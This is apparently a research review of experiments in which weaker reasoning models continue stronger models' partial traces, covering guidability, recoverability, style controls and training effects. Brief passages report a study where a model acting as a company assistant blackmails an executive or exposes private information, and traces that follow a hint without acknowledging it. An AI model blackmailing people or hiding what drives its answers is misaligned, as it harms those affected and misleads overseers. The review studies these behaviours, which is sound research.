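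The effect could be considerably larger. If a receiver's true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, its expected score on the selected problems would be 15% without any help, the same as the mean score at the 20% cut in mathematics. Real success rates probably cluster more at zero, which would make the true baseline lower, but Li and Goyal do not report a rerun without a prefix, so how much lower is unknown. The shared set is less exposed to this problem because it includes a question only if ten models each fail to solve it in eight attempts. Chance also cannot explain why scores rise from cut to cut, because the receiver attempts the same problems at every cut.

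A stricter rule reduces the effect without removing it. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on hard problems, kept a problem only if Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed it 128 times out of 128. In a later evaluation on these problems, without training or guidance, the same model succeeded on 0.57% of attempts, and its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts averaged 7.42%. This is about what one would expect, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.57% has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

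The experiments in *Reuse your FLOPs* started from 1,000 problems that a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all of 512 attempts. The researchers then kept sampling from the same model until they had a correct trace for each problem, so "unsolved" means only unsolved in a given number of attempts. Some of those traces may have reached the right answer by guessing. Bachmann and colleagues found that lucky guesses can considerably inflate the share of AIME 2025 problems that small Qwen2.5 models appear to solve when given many attempts.

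To measure the effect of a prefix, experiments need to compare the results with those of equally many fresh attempts without one. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for models that continue their own traces, though on problems they can solve. On MATH-500, the first tenth of the trace raised one 32B model's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over fresh attempts at the same problems, and the first half raised it by 6.4. Without the comparison, the high accuracy after a tenth of the trace would have looked like the effect of the prefix.

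### Does a fifth of a trace unlock unsolved problems?

Both Bachmann et al. and Li and Goyal let weaker models continue freely from a stronger model's partial reasoning trace, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions. The table compares the designs of their mathematics experiments.

| | Bachmann and colleagues | Li and Goyal |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | AIME 2024 or 2025, whether or not the receiver can solve them | Problems solved at most once in eight attempts, from five benchmarks |
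| Measure | Average accuracy | Success rate on the selected problems |
| Cuts | Separate result for each cut | Headline averages four cuts; appendix separates them |
| Receivers | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B | Ten reasoning models, 1.5B to 32B |
| Providers | Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, QwQ-32B |
| Text given | Raw traces, or a clean write-up for the Qwen2.5 models | Raw traces |
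| Check for leaked answers | None reported | Share of prefixes containing the answer |
| Comparison without a prefix | Average accuracy on the same problems | Only the attempts used for selection |

The choice of problems could explain the conflict by itself. For example, a receiver might solve 10 of 30 problems half the time and never solve the other 20. If a prefix raised its success rate to 80% on the first group and 3% on the second, its average accuracy would climb from 16.7% to 28.7%, which looks like the rapid improvement that Bachmann and colleagues plotted. A guidability test on the second group would give 3%, about the mean score on Li and Goyal's shared set at the 20% cut. Both measurements would be right, but most of the rise in the average would come from problems the receiver could already solve sometimes.

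Li and Goyal's headline scores average over prefixes of up to 80%, and their scores at 20% alone are even lower, so averaging over cuts cannot explain why the headline scores are low.

Leaked answers probably explain only a small part of the difference at the 20% cut, where 6.1% of Li and Goyal's prefixes contained the answer. That share may be higher on AIME as a whole, because providers probably reach the answer sooner on easier problems. The Qwen2.5 models may also have benefited from the more compact write-up.

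The models and benchmarks are harder to assess. Only 60 of Li and Goyal's 1,507 questions come from AIME, and the other study uses none of their receivers. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than all of those receivers, so it probably fails many problems that are only moderately difficult, and a short hint may be enough for it to solve some of those.

The individual sets are the fairest test of the "unlock" claim, and on them the two studies are closer than their abstracts suggest. With a fifth of a trace, receivers solved 10.8% to 20.8% of the problems they had almost always failed. If receivers solved 3% in a rerun without a prefix, Bachmann and colleagues would be right that a short prefix unlocks some problems, though it would leave most of them unsolved. Little of the effect would remain if the rerun figure were 12%.

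Testing only one cut point may also miss the step the weaker model needs. *Reuse your FLOPs* plots accuracy against prefix length separately for five hard problems. Accuracy stays near zero until the prefix reaches a key step, then jumps. If that step comes halfway through the trace, the first fifth will not help, even if the weaker model can use the step well once it appears. For training, the researchers cut their traces between 40% and 80% of the way through. Qu and colleagues used human-written solutions and searched for the shortest prefix that produced at least one success. They needed a fallback for problems where no prefix did.

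An experimenter could decide between the two accounts by testing the receivers from both studies on the same problems. A first batch of attempts would estimate each receiver's success rate on each problem. Each receiver would then make at least a hundred fresh attempts per problem with the first fifth of a trace and as many without it, under the same token limit. The experimenter would exclude prefixes that contain the answer and report the gain separately for problems the receiver never solved in the first batch, solved occasionally, and solved often. A clear gain on the never-solved problems would support Bachmann and colleagues. If the gain appeared only on problems the receiver already solved sometimes, the prefix would be making the receiver more reliable, and the rising average in Bachmann and colleagues' study would not be evidence that the prefix had supplied something the receiver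 could not produce itself.

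## Testing whether unfamiliar text distorts the curve

A receiver that fails after another model's prefix may lack an ability, or it may handle the text badly because it would never have written it. Success is also ambiguous, since the receiver may have used the step the experimenter intended, drifted toward the provider's conclusion, or picked up a more careful way of working. Even a constant penalty for unfamiliar text can make a hard step look easier than it is, as in the invented 0.7 example. Real losses are hard to attribute. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's drop below its baseline in *Reasoning Relay* could be due to unfamiliar text or to wrong solutions among the prefixes.

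### Controls for length, style and vocabulary

A prefix might raise accuracy just by being long or by looking like reasoning. To test this, Ballon and colleagues forced five models (three sizes of Qwen3 and two of gpt-oss) to choose an option on GPQA Diamond and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Each model answered with its own trace in the reasoning field and with three kinds of replacement text of the same length. The table gives the range of results across models and benchmarks.

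| Text in the reasoning field | What it shares with the real trace | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own complete trace | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| Random tokens | Length | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| The model's trace for another question | Length and style | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| The model's own trace, tokens shuffled | Length and vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 points |

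Neither length nor a reasoning-like style explains the gains. Vocabulary explains a small part, perhaps because a shuffled trace still mentions the favoured option more often than the others, which could lead the model to choose it. The losses from another question's trace may occur because the trace can name an option letter, and a model that copies that letter will be right only by chance.

Every real trace in these controls came from the model that then answered. The controls therefore show that relevant content helps a model when it is in the model's own style, but they do not test whether the same content would help less as a prefix in another model's style.

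Random tokens barely lowered accuracy, even though they are about as unfamiliar as text can be. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar text is harmless. The baseline was an empty reasoning field, so there was no reasoning to disrupt, and on GPQA Diamond it scored only 6 to 17 points above blind guessing, which left little accuracy to lose. The models also had to answer without reasoning further, so they couldn't go astray while continuing from strange text.

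### Rescue from wrong prefixes, and anchoring on them

Ballon and colleagues also transferred wrong reasoning between models, mostly from weaker to stronger ones. At each cut, they kept only the questions on which the first model's forced answer was wrong, and gave those prefixes to a second model. The rescue rate is how often the second model still answers correctly, and the anchoring rate is how often it repeats the first model's wrong option. The ranges below cover all pairs of models.

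| Benchmark and measure | Forced, 20% cut | Forced, 80% cut | Free, 20% cut | Free, 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, rescue | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, anchoring | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, rescue | 13.9–29.5% | 9.2–23.9% | 46.4–69.4% | 21.2–45.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, anchoring | 28.3–42.2% | 56.6–74.8% | 14.2–23.9% | 40.2–60.3% |

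Free continuation rescues far more answers than forced answering. Both rules start from the same questions and prefixes, so this comparison is sound. The trend from the 20% cut to the 80% cut is harder to interpret because the set of questions changes. The questions that the first model still gets wrong near the end of its trace are probably harder, and a second model would fail more of them even without a prefix. The two models may also share a misconception, and the anchoring rate counts every repeated error, including those the second model would have made alone.

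Models also repeat wrong answers when they continue their own text, so anchoring does not require text from another model. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut five reasoning models' traces at 75% of their length and had the same model write a new ending. Across four mathematics and science benchmarks, a correct answer reappeared 45% to 96% of the time and a wrong one 14% to 62%. The 62% rate is close to the highest free-continuation anchoring rates in the table, although the models and tasks differ.

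Text from a different model may even influence a model less than its own text does. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) examined 366 handoffs between agents in which the sender's view of a case differed from the view the receiver had formed from the evidence alone. Receivers adopted the sender's view 76% of the time when both agents ran on the same model and 53% when they ran on different ones. These were opinions passed on in messages, though, and receivers may have adopted same-model views more often simply because they could more easily reach those views themselves.

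The same pull can produce a success. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint toward a wrong option. The researchers chose 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace after every sentence, removed the hint from the question, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible.

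If the hinted option had been correct, the result would have looked like an ordinary prefix curve for a problem with evenly spread difficulty. The prefix passed on a bias toward one option, built up from many small choices about which facts to recall and when to backtrack. A program that searches prefixes for the final answer would not detect this bias.

### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal tested what they call recoverability, or how well models resist irrelevant reasoning. For mathematics, they used 200 questions that all fifteen of their models had solved in each of eight attempts. They cut a model's own trace at 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its length, added "Wait. Let me think", and then inserted the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question. The model could continue freely, and it succeeded if it returned to the original question and solved it.

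Success fell from 100% to an average of 74.9%. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns give results for a distraction at the start of the reasoning field, without and then with the opening paragraph of the model's original trace.

| Model | Unaided benchmark average | Recoverability, all positions | Distraction at the start | Same, opening paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
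| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |
| Average of all fifteen | 67.4% | 74.9% | 55.9% | 84.5% |

AM-Thinking-32B has the highest unaided accuracy of the fifteen models but recovers from a bad prefix only a third of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovers. A receiver's benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will recover.

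The opening paragraph usually just restates the problem, yet keeping it recovers about two thirds of the loss from a distraction at the start. Li and Goyal suggest that the restatement keeps the later reasoning on the right problem.

They also report improvements at the later positions, which is puzzling because a prefix that covers 20% or more of the original trace should already include its opening paragraph. Keeping the paragraph should therefore change nothing, yet individual scores at these positions changed by between −29.5 and +34 points. Some other difference between the two runs must have affected the scores, so only the result at the start is a clean test. They also overstate the improvement slightly in their summary, which lists LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B as the only models whose average stays below 83.5%, although QwQ-32B averaged 79.0%.

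Receivers given a piece from the middle or end of a trace may lose accuracy because the opening is missing, whatever the piece contains. The ordinary experiment avoids this because a provider's prefix normally begins with the provider's restatement of the problem.

The distracting text was on the wrong subject but in the model's own style, so the main test measures resistance to irrelevant content. Li and Goyal then repeated the test with distracting text from five other models, which also changed the style. The average fell only from 74.9% to 74.4%. Only R1-Qwen-1.5B changed by more than 5 points, and it recovered better from the other models' text. For this kind of prefix at least, it matters little which model wrote it.

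### Same content in different words

To isolate the effect of style, an experimenter has to change a prefix's wording but keep its content. One of the seven tests in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) does this. The researchers collected correct traces from nine reasoning models on problems all nine had solved. They altered each trace at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length and had the model that wrote it continue eight times. They counted a trace as robust if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

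Most models recovered from nearly every insertion, including random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a false mathematical fact. In one test, the researchers inserted a single correct step written by another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In a published example, the receiving model writes "Wait, actually, that's correct", then checks the step and continues.

The most consistent loss came when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased the whole prefix, despite a manual check of 100 paraphrases meant to confirm that they preserved the content. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces express doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with 7% in the paraphrased prefixes. The models continued in this more confident style, expressing doubt in 8% of the sentences they wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter.

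Adding the word "Wait" after the paraphrase recovered some of the loss. On logic problems, it raised the share of robust traces by 3 points when the traces were cut at 10%, and by a fraction of a point when they were cut near the end. Because "Wait" carries no information about the problem, it can only help by changing what the model does next, so part of the loss must come from style.

This comes closest to directly measuring the effect of unfamiliar wording, which was modest, as robustness stayed high. But the models could solve the problems used in the test, and the paraphraser was not a reasoning model. A provider that is a reasoning model would keep most of its doubts in the trace. The risk of distortion is greater with clean write-ups, which leave out false starts and hesitation. A reasoning model that continues from one may check its work less than it normally would.

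### A model's own prefixes compared with another model's

Li and Goyal tried to rule out distribution shift as the reason for their low guidability scores. They gave receivers correct partial traces from the stronger providers on problems the receivers had solved in all eight attempts. Success rates ranged from 98.1% to 99.7%, so Li and Goyal concluded that the low scores on hard problems reflect the receivers' own limits.

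The result does rule out a large, uniform penalty. If foreign text multiplied every chance of success by 0.7, no receiver could have scored much above 70%, except by copying a stated answer. The missing one or two points may not be a penalty either, because a model that solves a problem 98% of the time will usually solve it eight times in a row.

But easy problems are an insensitive test. Suppose unfamiliar text halves a receiver's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A 99% chance of success falls to 98%, but a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25, falls to about 11%. A penalty too small to detect on easy problems could therefore remove almost half of the successes on hard ones.

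A smaller test by von Recum and colleagues could more easily reveal a penalty. They altered traces from three models at the 30% point and had each model continue its own traces and the others'. The table gives the percentage of robust traces.

| Model that continued the trace | Trace by R1-Qwen-1.5B | Trace by R1-Llama-8B | Trace by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
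| R1-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

R1-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, did about 2 points better with either of the other models' traces than with its own, so any harm from unfamiliar wording was no larger than the benefit of better content. R1-Llama-8B did equally well with its own traces and QwQ-32B's. Performance depended far more on the receiver than on the provider. The test is limited because all three models had already solved these problems. Also, R1-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Llama-8B both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so their styles are probably similar.

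### Whether models notice changed reasoning

A receiver might also fail because it detects that the prefix isn't its own and relies on it less. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this with four large open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They warned each model that someone might have modified its reasoning. In half the cases, they replaced the first half of the model's trace with another model's, paraphrased it, or inserted an irrelevant sentence. The model then finished the problem and reported whether it had detected a change.

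Accuracy was usually close to the 50% expected from guessing, and often below it for replaced and paraphrased prefixes. In a related test with complete traces, models that were not warned about the changes did not comment on them. The models were also no better at spotting alterations in their own traces than in another model's. They found a single paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time when asked to, but they found an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of the traces on MMLU-Pro questions.

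Open suspicion therefore probably explains few failures in prefix experiments, which never warn the receiver. The evidence is weakest on AIME, where 30 problems with one attempt each leave a margin of error of about 18 points. A model can also react to foreign text without reporting it, because unfamiliar words change its next-token probabilities even when it can't identify them as foreign. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that the first 1% of a Claude Opus 4.8 trace made Kimi K3's later wording more like Opus's, but found no consistent shift in three other model pairs.

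### Edited text and resampled text

Macar and colleagues argue that researchers testing what a piece of reasoning does should use only on-policy edits, meaning text the model could plausibly have written at that point. They call other edits off-policy. In their experiments, a model acting as a company's assistant could blackmail an executive or, in a second scenario, expose private information. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as doubts or ethical considerations.

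Inserting off-policy sentences changed the final decision very little. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. Inserting these had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. The table shows how often an insertion did not affect the reasoning immediately around it.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No local effect, blackmail | No local effect, exposure of information |
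|---|---|---|
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, sentences from the same model's other traces failed as often as sentences from another model. This suggests that fit with the preceding text matters more than authorship. A provider's prefix has an advantage because it is continuous text about the right problem, with only one join, at the cut. A receiver may therefore ignore a long foreign prefix less readily than the small effects of single inserted sentences suggest.

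Prefix-truncation experiments are meant to find steps that the receiver can't write, so resampling from the receiver can't simply replace the provider's text either. If the decisive step appears in none of 10,000 samples, the experimenter has no on-policy version of it to insert.

### Formatting and token limits

Some distortions come from the experimental setup. Qwen3-8B put its answer inside a LaTeX box in 27% of the traces that Ballon and colleagues collected. When they forced a one-letter answer, the leftover formatting biased the model toward option A, and its accuracy dropped between the 90% cut and the complete trace. A reader could mistake that drop for evidence that the last tenth of the reasoning was harmful. A prefix from another model can also contain formatting that the model completing it handles differently.

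Mismatched labels on multiple-choice options can cause a similar error. In one of the replaced traces used by Napa and colleagues, the letters B, C and D referred to different options from those in the question. Qwen3-235B detected the mismatch, but a receiver that did not would give a wrong answer even if the reasoning was correct. Experimenters can prevent this by showing the provider and the receiver the options in the same order.

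Token limits can also distort the curve. Ballon and colleagues let a receiver use whatever remained of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. An 80% prefix from a 28,000-token trace takes up 22,400 tokens, which leaves about 10,000 in the Qwen3 models' 32,768-token window but more than 100,000 for a gpt-oss receiver. If the prefix's style makes the receiver write more, or the receiver starts the problem again, a Qwen3 model could run out of room where a gpt-oss model would not.

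### A design that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate the effect of the weaker model's ability from the effect of unfamiliar text by varying the prefix's content and style independently. The table lists the comparisons this experiment would need and the nearest existing tests.

| Comparison | What it would show | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own correct prefix or the provider's | Whether foreign prefixes help less | Run by von Recum and colleagues on solvable problems; not on hard ones |
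| Provider's prefix as written or in the receiver's style | The cost of style alone | Not run; von Recum and colleagues tested only the reverse |
| Provider's prefixes with similar content but different log-probabilities under the receiver | Whether less likely text lowers accuracy | Not run |
| The same number of tokens left after every prefix | Whether token limits shape the curve | Run in part, with a fixed limit, by Cheng and colleagues |
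| Prefix in the receiver's native reasoning format | Removes one source of error | Run by Ballon and colleagues, Li and Goyal, and Cheng and colleagues |

Suppose a receiver solves a set of hard problems in 10% of attempts without a prefix, 25% with the provider's prefix as written, and 40% with the same content in the receiver's own style. The content would then raise the success rate by 30 points, but unfamiliar wording would remove half of that gain. If the success rate were 25% with either version of the prefix, style would make no difference, and the remaining failures would be better evidence that the receiver lacks a necessary ability.

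An experimenter can compare the provider's prefixes with prefixes from the receiver's own correct traces. A receiver that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to produce one correct trace, which is practical for a small model. *Reuse your FLOPs* did this for much harder problems. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter should cut both traces after the same step, not at the same percentage of their length, and discard traces that reached the answer by a lucky guess.

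**The provider's content in the receiver's style.** This is the most informative comparison and the hardest to build. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a study of how models take on the style of earlier turns in a conversation, planned a similar design but had to abandon it. Two other models rewrote each turn to match a target style, using three sample passages. Versions meant to be in different styles differed by at most 1.5 units on the study's measure, compared with 15 to 24 for the originals. The rewriting removed the old style without adding the new one, and it introduced the rewriting models' own style.

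The receiver itself could instead restate the provider's prefix. It might drop a step it cannot follow or add one of its own, so a separate check would have to confirm that the mathematics is unchanged. The restatement should also keep the provider's expressions of doubt, since removing them lowers accuracy. As a further control, the receiver could restate its own prefixes the same way. Any resulting loss in accuracy would come from the rewriting and could be subtracted.

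An experimenter could sample many correct traces from the provider, cut them after the same step, and compare the receiver's accuracy on prefixes to which it assigns high and low log-probability. If accuracy did not depend on log-probability, unfamiliar wording would be an unlikely explanation for failures. However, a step may have low log-probability because it contains the idea the receiver lacks, and matching prefixes on log-probability would then remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

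The danger is small for short insights. Over 500 tokens, a prefix with an average log-probability of −0.3 totals −150, while one with an average of −0.9 totals −450. A decisive token that the receiver gives a probability of 0.01 contributes only −4.6, so the difference between the prefixes comes almost entirely from style. If the missing idea is a whole method that takes hundreds of tokens to write out, the experimenter should calculate the match only on the text before the method begins.

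**Token limits and format.** The token limit should be high enough that few runs reach it, and the experimenter should report how many do. Leaving the same number of tokens after every prefix makes the foreign and familiar conditions comparable. But it also gives the receiver more reasoning in total than it has at the baseline, so a second baseline should raise the limit by the length of the prefix. The prefix should go in the receiver's reasoning field, inside the receiver's own markers. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu and colleagues put it in the user's message, which adds another difference from the receiver's normal work.

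The first comparison is impossible on problems the receiver never solves, because it has no correct prefixes of its own. An experimenter could measure the penalty on problems the receiver solves between 1% and 10% of the time and see whether it grows as the problems get harder. On the never-solved problems, an experimenter can test whether the wording causes a penalty only by using restated or likelihood-matched versions of the provider's text.

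## Training studies that change how a model uses prefixes

Training studies can help show whether a model has a poor prefix curve because it lacks an ability or because it has a habit that training can change. If training improves the model's use of prefixes but barely changes its unaided accuracy, the poor curve was largely due to habit. If both improve, the model may simply have become better at the problems.

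The studies use reinforcement learning and distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to predict the output of a stronger one (the teacher), usually by imitating its traces token by token. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* that in this standard form the student practises only on prefixes the teacher wrote, so an early mistake of its own can lead it into text unlike anything in its training.

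### Inherited weaknesses and their repair

Li and Goyal studied why recoverability, the ability to return to a problem after misleading text, varies so much. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from one of three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The teachers have similar benchmark scores, but AM-Thinking-32B recovered less than half as often as the other two in the earlier test.

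After 300 training steps, AM-Thinking-32B's students recovered significantly less often than the other teachers' students, although their accuracy on MATH-500 and their guidability were similar. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same gap in recoverability. Every training trace had reached the right answer, so the students must have picked up the weakness from the way the teacher reasons. Only one teacher recovered poorly, so this is weak evidence that students generally inherit the weakness. It does show that two receivers of similar accuracy can respond differently to the same text because they learned from different teachers.

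Li and Goyal then trained the two AM-trained students with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, starting from step 400, when further supervised training had stopped helping. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 percentage points, closing the gap with the other teachers' students, while accuracy rose by only 5.4 to 7.6 points. The recoverability test uses problems the model can already solve, so the students' poor recovery was mostly a habit. Li and Goyal suggest that supervised training shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering. They did not test this explanation.

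Guidability, the success rate on hard problems with a correct partial trace, rose by 8.3 to 8.7 points. This gain is harder to interpret because it is barely larger than the gain in accuracy. If the set of hard problems stayed the same, a model that had become better at mathematics would solve more of them with or without a prefix. If Li and Goyal selected new problems for each checkpoint, the scores before and after training are not directly comparable. Showing that the model had become better at using guidance would require a matching run without prefixes.

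The amount of training data also affected how stable these measurements were. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on either 600 to 800 carefully selected examples or more than 8,000 mixed ones. Recoverability differed markedly between checkpoints of similar accuracy when the training set was small, but varied little when it was large. The results of a prefix experiment on a model trained with few examples may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training.

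### Equal accuracy with different curves

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) changed a model's prefix curves but left it little more accurate than a comparison model. They started with R1-Qwen-1.5B, also one of Li and Goyal's receivers, and found 2,147 MATH problems that it solved on 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. A model learns little from such problems through ordinary reinforcement learning because nearly every attempt succeeds.

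For each problem, the researchers took one of the rare wrong traces and cut it where the model's chance of still reaching the right answer was closest to 50%. They then trained the model to continue from that point. A second version, which needed less computation, cut every wrong trace at half its length. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5% with the first version and 44.3% with the second. Another copy of the model, trained on the same number of medium-difficulty problems without prefixes, reached 44.0%.

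Kim and colleagues then measured curves on 131 MATH-500 questions that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each question, each model continued one of its own wrong responses and one of its correct ones, 32 times from each cut. The table shows accuracy at the 30% cut.

| Training | No prefix | 30% of a wrong response | 30% of a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
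| Nearly always solved problems, no prefix | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Medium-difficulty problems, no prefix | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong prefixes, cut near 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong prefixes, cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

The last three models have almost the same accuracy without a prefix, but a correct prefix raises accuracy by 19 points for the model trained on medium-difficulty problems and by only 12 for the two trained on wrong prefixes. Chance may explain part of this difference, since each curve uses only one response per question. However, the two models trained on wrong prefixes have similar results, and the pattern holds at the other cuts.

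Kim and colleagues call the smaller gain a mild trade-off, in which the model departs more often from correct reasoning. Much of it may be simple arithmetic. Let p be a model's unaided success rate on a problem, C its average potential after the opening of its own correct traces, and W its average potential after the opening of its wrong ones. The potential averaged over all of a model's own traces stays at p, as the martingale property requires, so at a cut after a fixed number of tokens

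pC + (1 − p)W = p.

If p is 0.5 and W is 0.38, C must be 0.62. If training raises W to 0.47 and leaves p unchanged, C must fall to 0.53. With p unchanged, a model that recovers better from its bad starts therefore gains less from its good ones. The published figures don't fit the equation exactly, because traces are cut at percentages of their length and p varies between questions, but they change in the predicted direction.

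So a shallow curve along a model's own correct traces may mean that its early steps matter less because it can recover from bad ones, rather than that it makes poor use of a good start. The equation does not apply to prefixes from another model, and Kim and colleagues did not test any, so it is unclear how this training would affect a cross-model curve.

### Practising from prefixes the model would rarely write

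*Reuse your FLOPs* used correct prefixes to train models on the 1,000 problems that the distilled Llama model had failed 512 times. The researchers took three prefixes from each problem's correct trace and trained the model on these 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals. They updated the model only on the text it wrote after the prefix, so they never directly trained it to imitate the prefix.

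The strongest alternative to prefix training first trained the model to imitate the same correct traces and then applied reinforcement learning. With equal computation, including the computation used to find the traces, the distilled Llama-3.1-8B scored more than 45 percentage points higher with prefix training than with this alternative, and Qwen3-4B scored 30 points higher. The models were tested without prefixes, but on problems they had trained on. Results on new problems are better evidence of a general change, and the Llama model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

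Failing a problem 512 times therefore did not mean that the Llama model would always fail it. But the training improved both models' unaided accuracy as well as their use of prefixes, so they may have acquired the necessary ability during training rather than already having it and failing to use it.

#### How the whole curve moves

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model only on prefixes within a certain range of lengths and measured its accuracy across the full range of prefix lengths during training. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix at all, even though the model had never trained on problems without one. The researchers call this back-generalization. When all the training prefixes were very long, accuracy without a prefix took much longer to improve, but it had risen somewhat by step 800.

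The effect was weaker when another model wrote the prefixes. After 800 steps of training on only the later parts of Qwen3-4B's traces, the Llama model had improved little on short prefixes or on problems without a prefix. When training used a wider range of prefix lengths, the improvement did extend to these cases. In the main training mixture, which included problems without a prefix, Qwen's prefixes helped Llama about as much as Llama's own. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less, perhaps because Llama is the less capable model.

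A jump in a prefix curve therefore describes a model at one stage of its training. If practice on the second half of a solution makes the model better at starting it, the model's difficulties with the two parts were at least partly related. This is another reason to doubt that each step has an independent chance of success.

#### Learning a different solution

The model did more than memorise the prefixes. On one hard problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about which lists of numbers can describe the connections in a network. At the start of training, the model used this theorem in nearly 90% of its continuations, and fewer than 2% contained an approach that the researchers identified by the words "Dirichlet Theorem". As training continued, the first approach became steadily less common and the second became more common. The same shift occurred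 when the model attempted the problem without a prefix.

The researchers also measured how likely the model was to reproduce text it had seen. They used two related problems, one about scheduling games in a sports league and the other about friendships among 300 people. The model practised solving the league problem with the friendship problem and its full solution placed before the league problem. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts reached 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had not practised solving. But the probability it assigned to the friendship solution it had seen barely rose, and it tended to write different text that led to the same answer.

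The evidence on the choice of theorem comes from one problem, and the evidence on probabilities comes from one pair, which involves a complete solution to another problem instead of a partial trace. It still weakens the inference that a jump in success rate reveals a specific step the model was missing. A prefix that contains the Erdős–Gallai theorem may raise the success rate, but if the model later learns to solve the problem another way, the theorem was sufficient for the model at the time but not necessary.

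### Training a model to answer early

Forcing an answer means the model must respond before its reasoning is complete, which most reasoning models have had little reason to learn. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained models to do this. A frozen copy of the model wrote a full trace and an answer. The copy in training saw only a random fraction of that trace, from none to nearly all, and learned to match the frozen copy's probabilities for the answer. The training used no answer key, so the frozen copy's mistakes remained in the data.

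The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy when a token limit stopped its reasoning, before and after this training. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each set of problems. Dolci Math was the hardest of the three sets for this model.

| Token limit | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | Dolci Math, before | Dolci Math, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
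| 128 | 26.3% | 63.5% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| 512 | 83.2% | 92.1% | 45.4% | 58.0% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| 2,048 | 93.6% | 93.8% | 80.8% | 85.6% | 17.2% | 19.9% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% | 34.2% | 24.2% |

On GSM8K's grade-school problems, accuracy rose by 37 points at 128 tokens and fell by about one point at the highest limit. The original model's low score at 128 tokens was therefore a poor measure of its ability. On Dolci Math, accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points at short limits and fell by 10 at the highest limit. Practice at answering early could not replace the long calculations these problems seem to require, and it may have taught the model to stop too soon.

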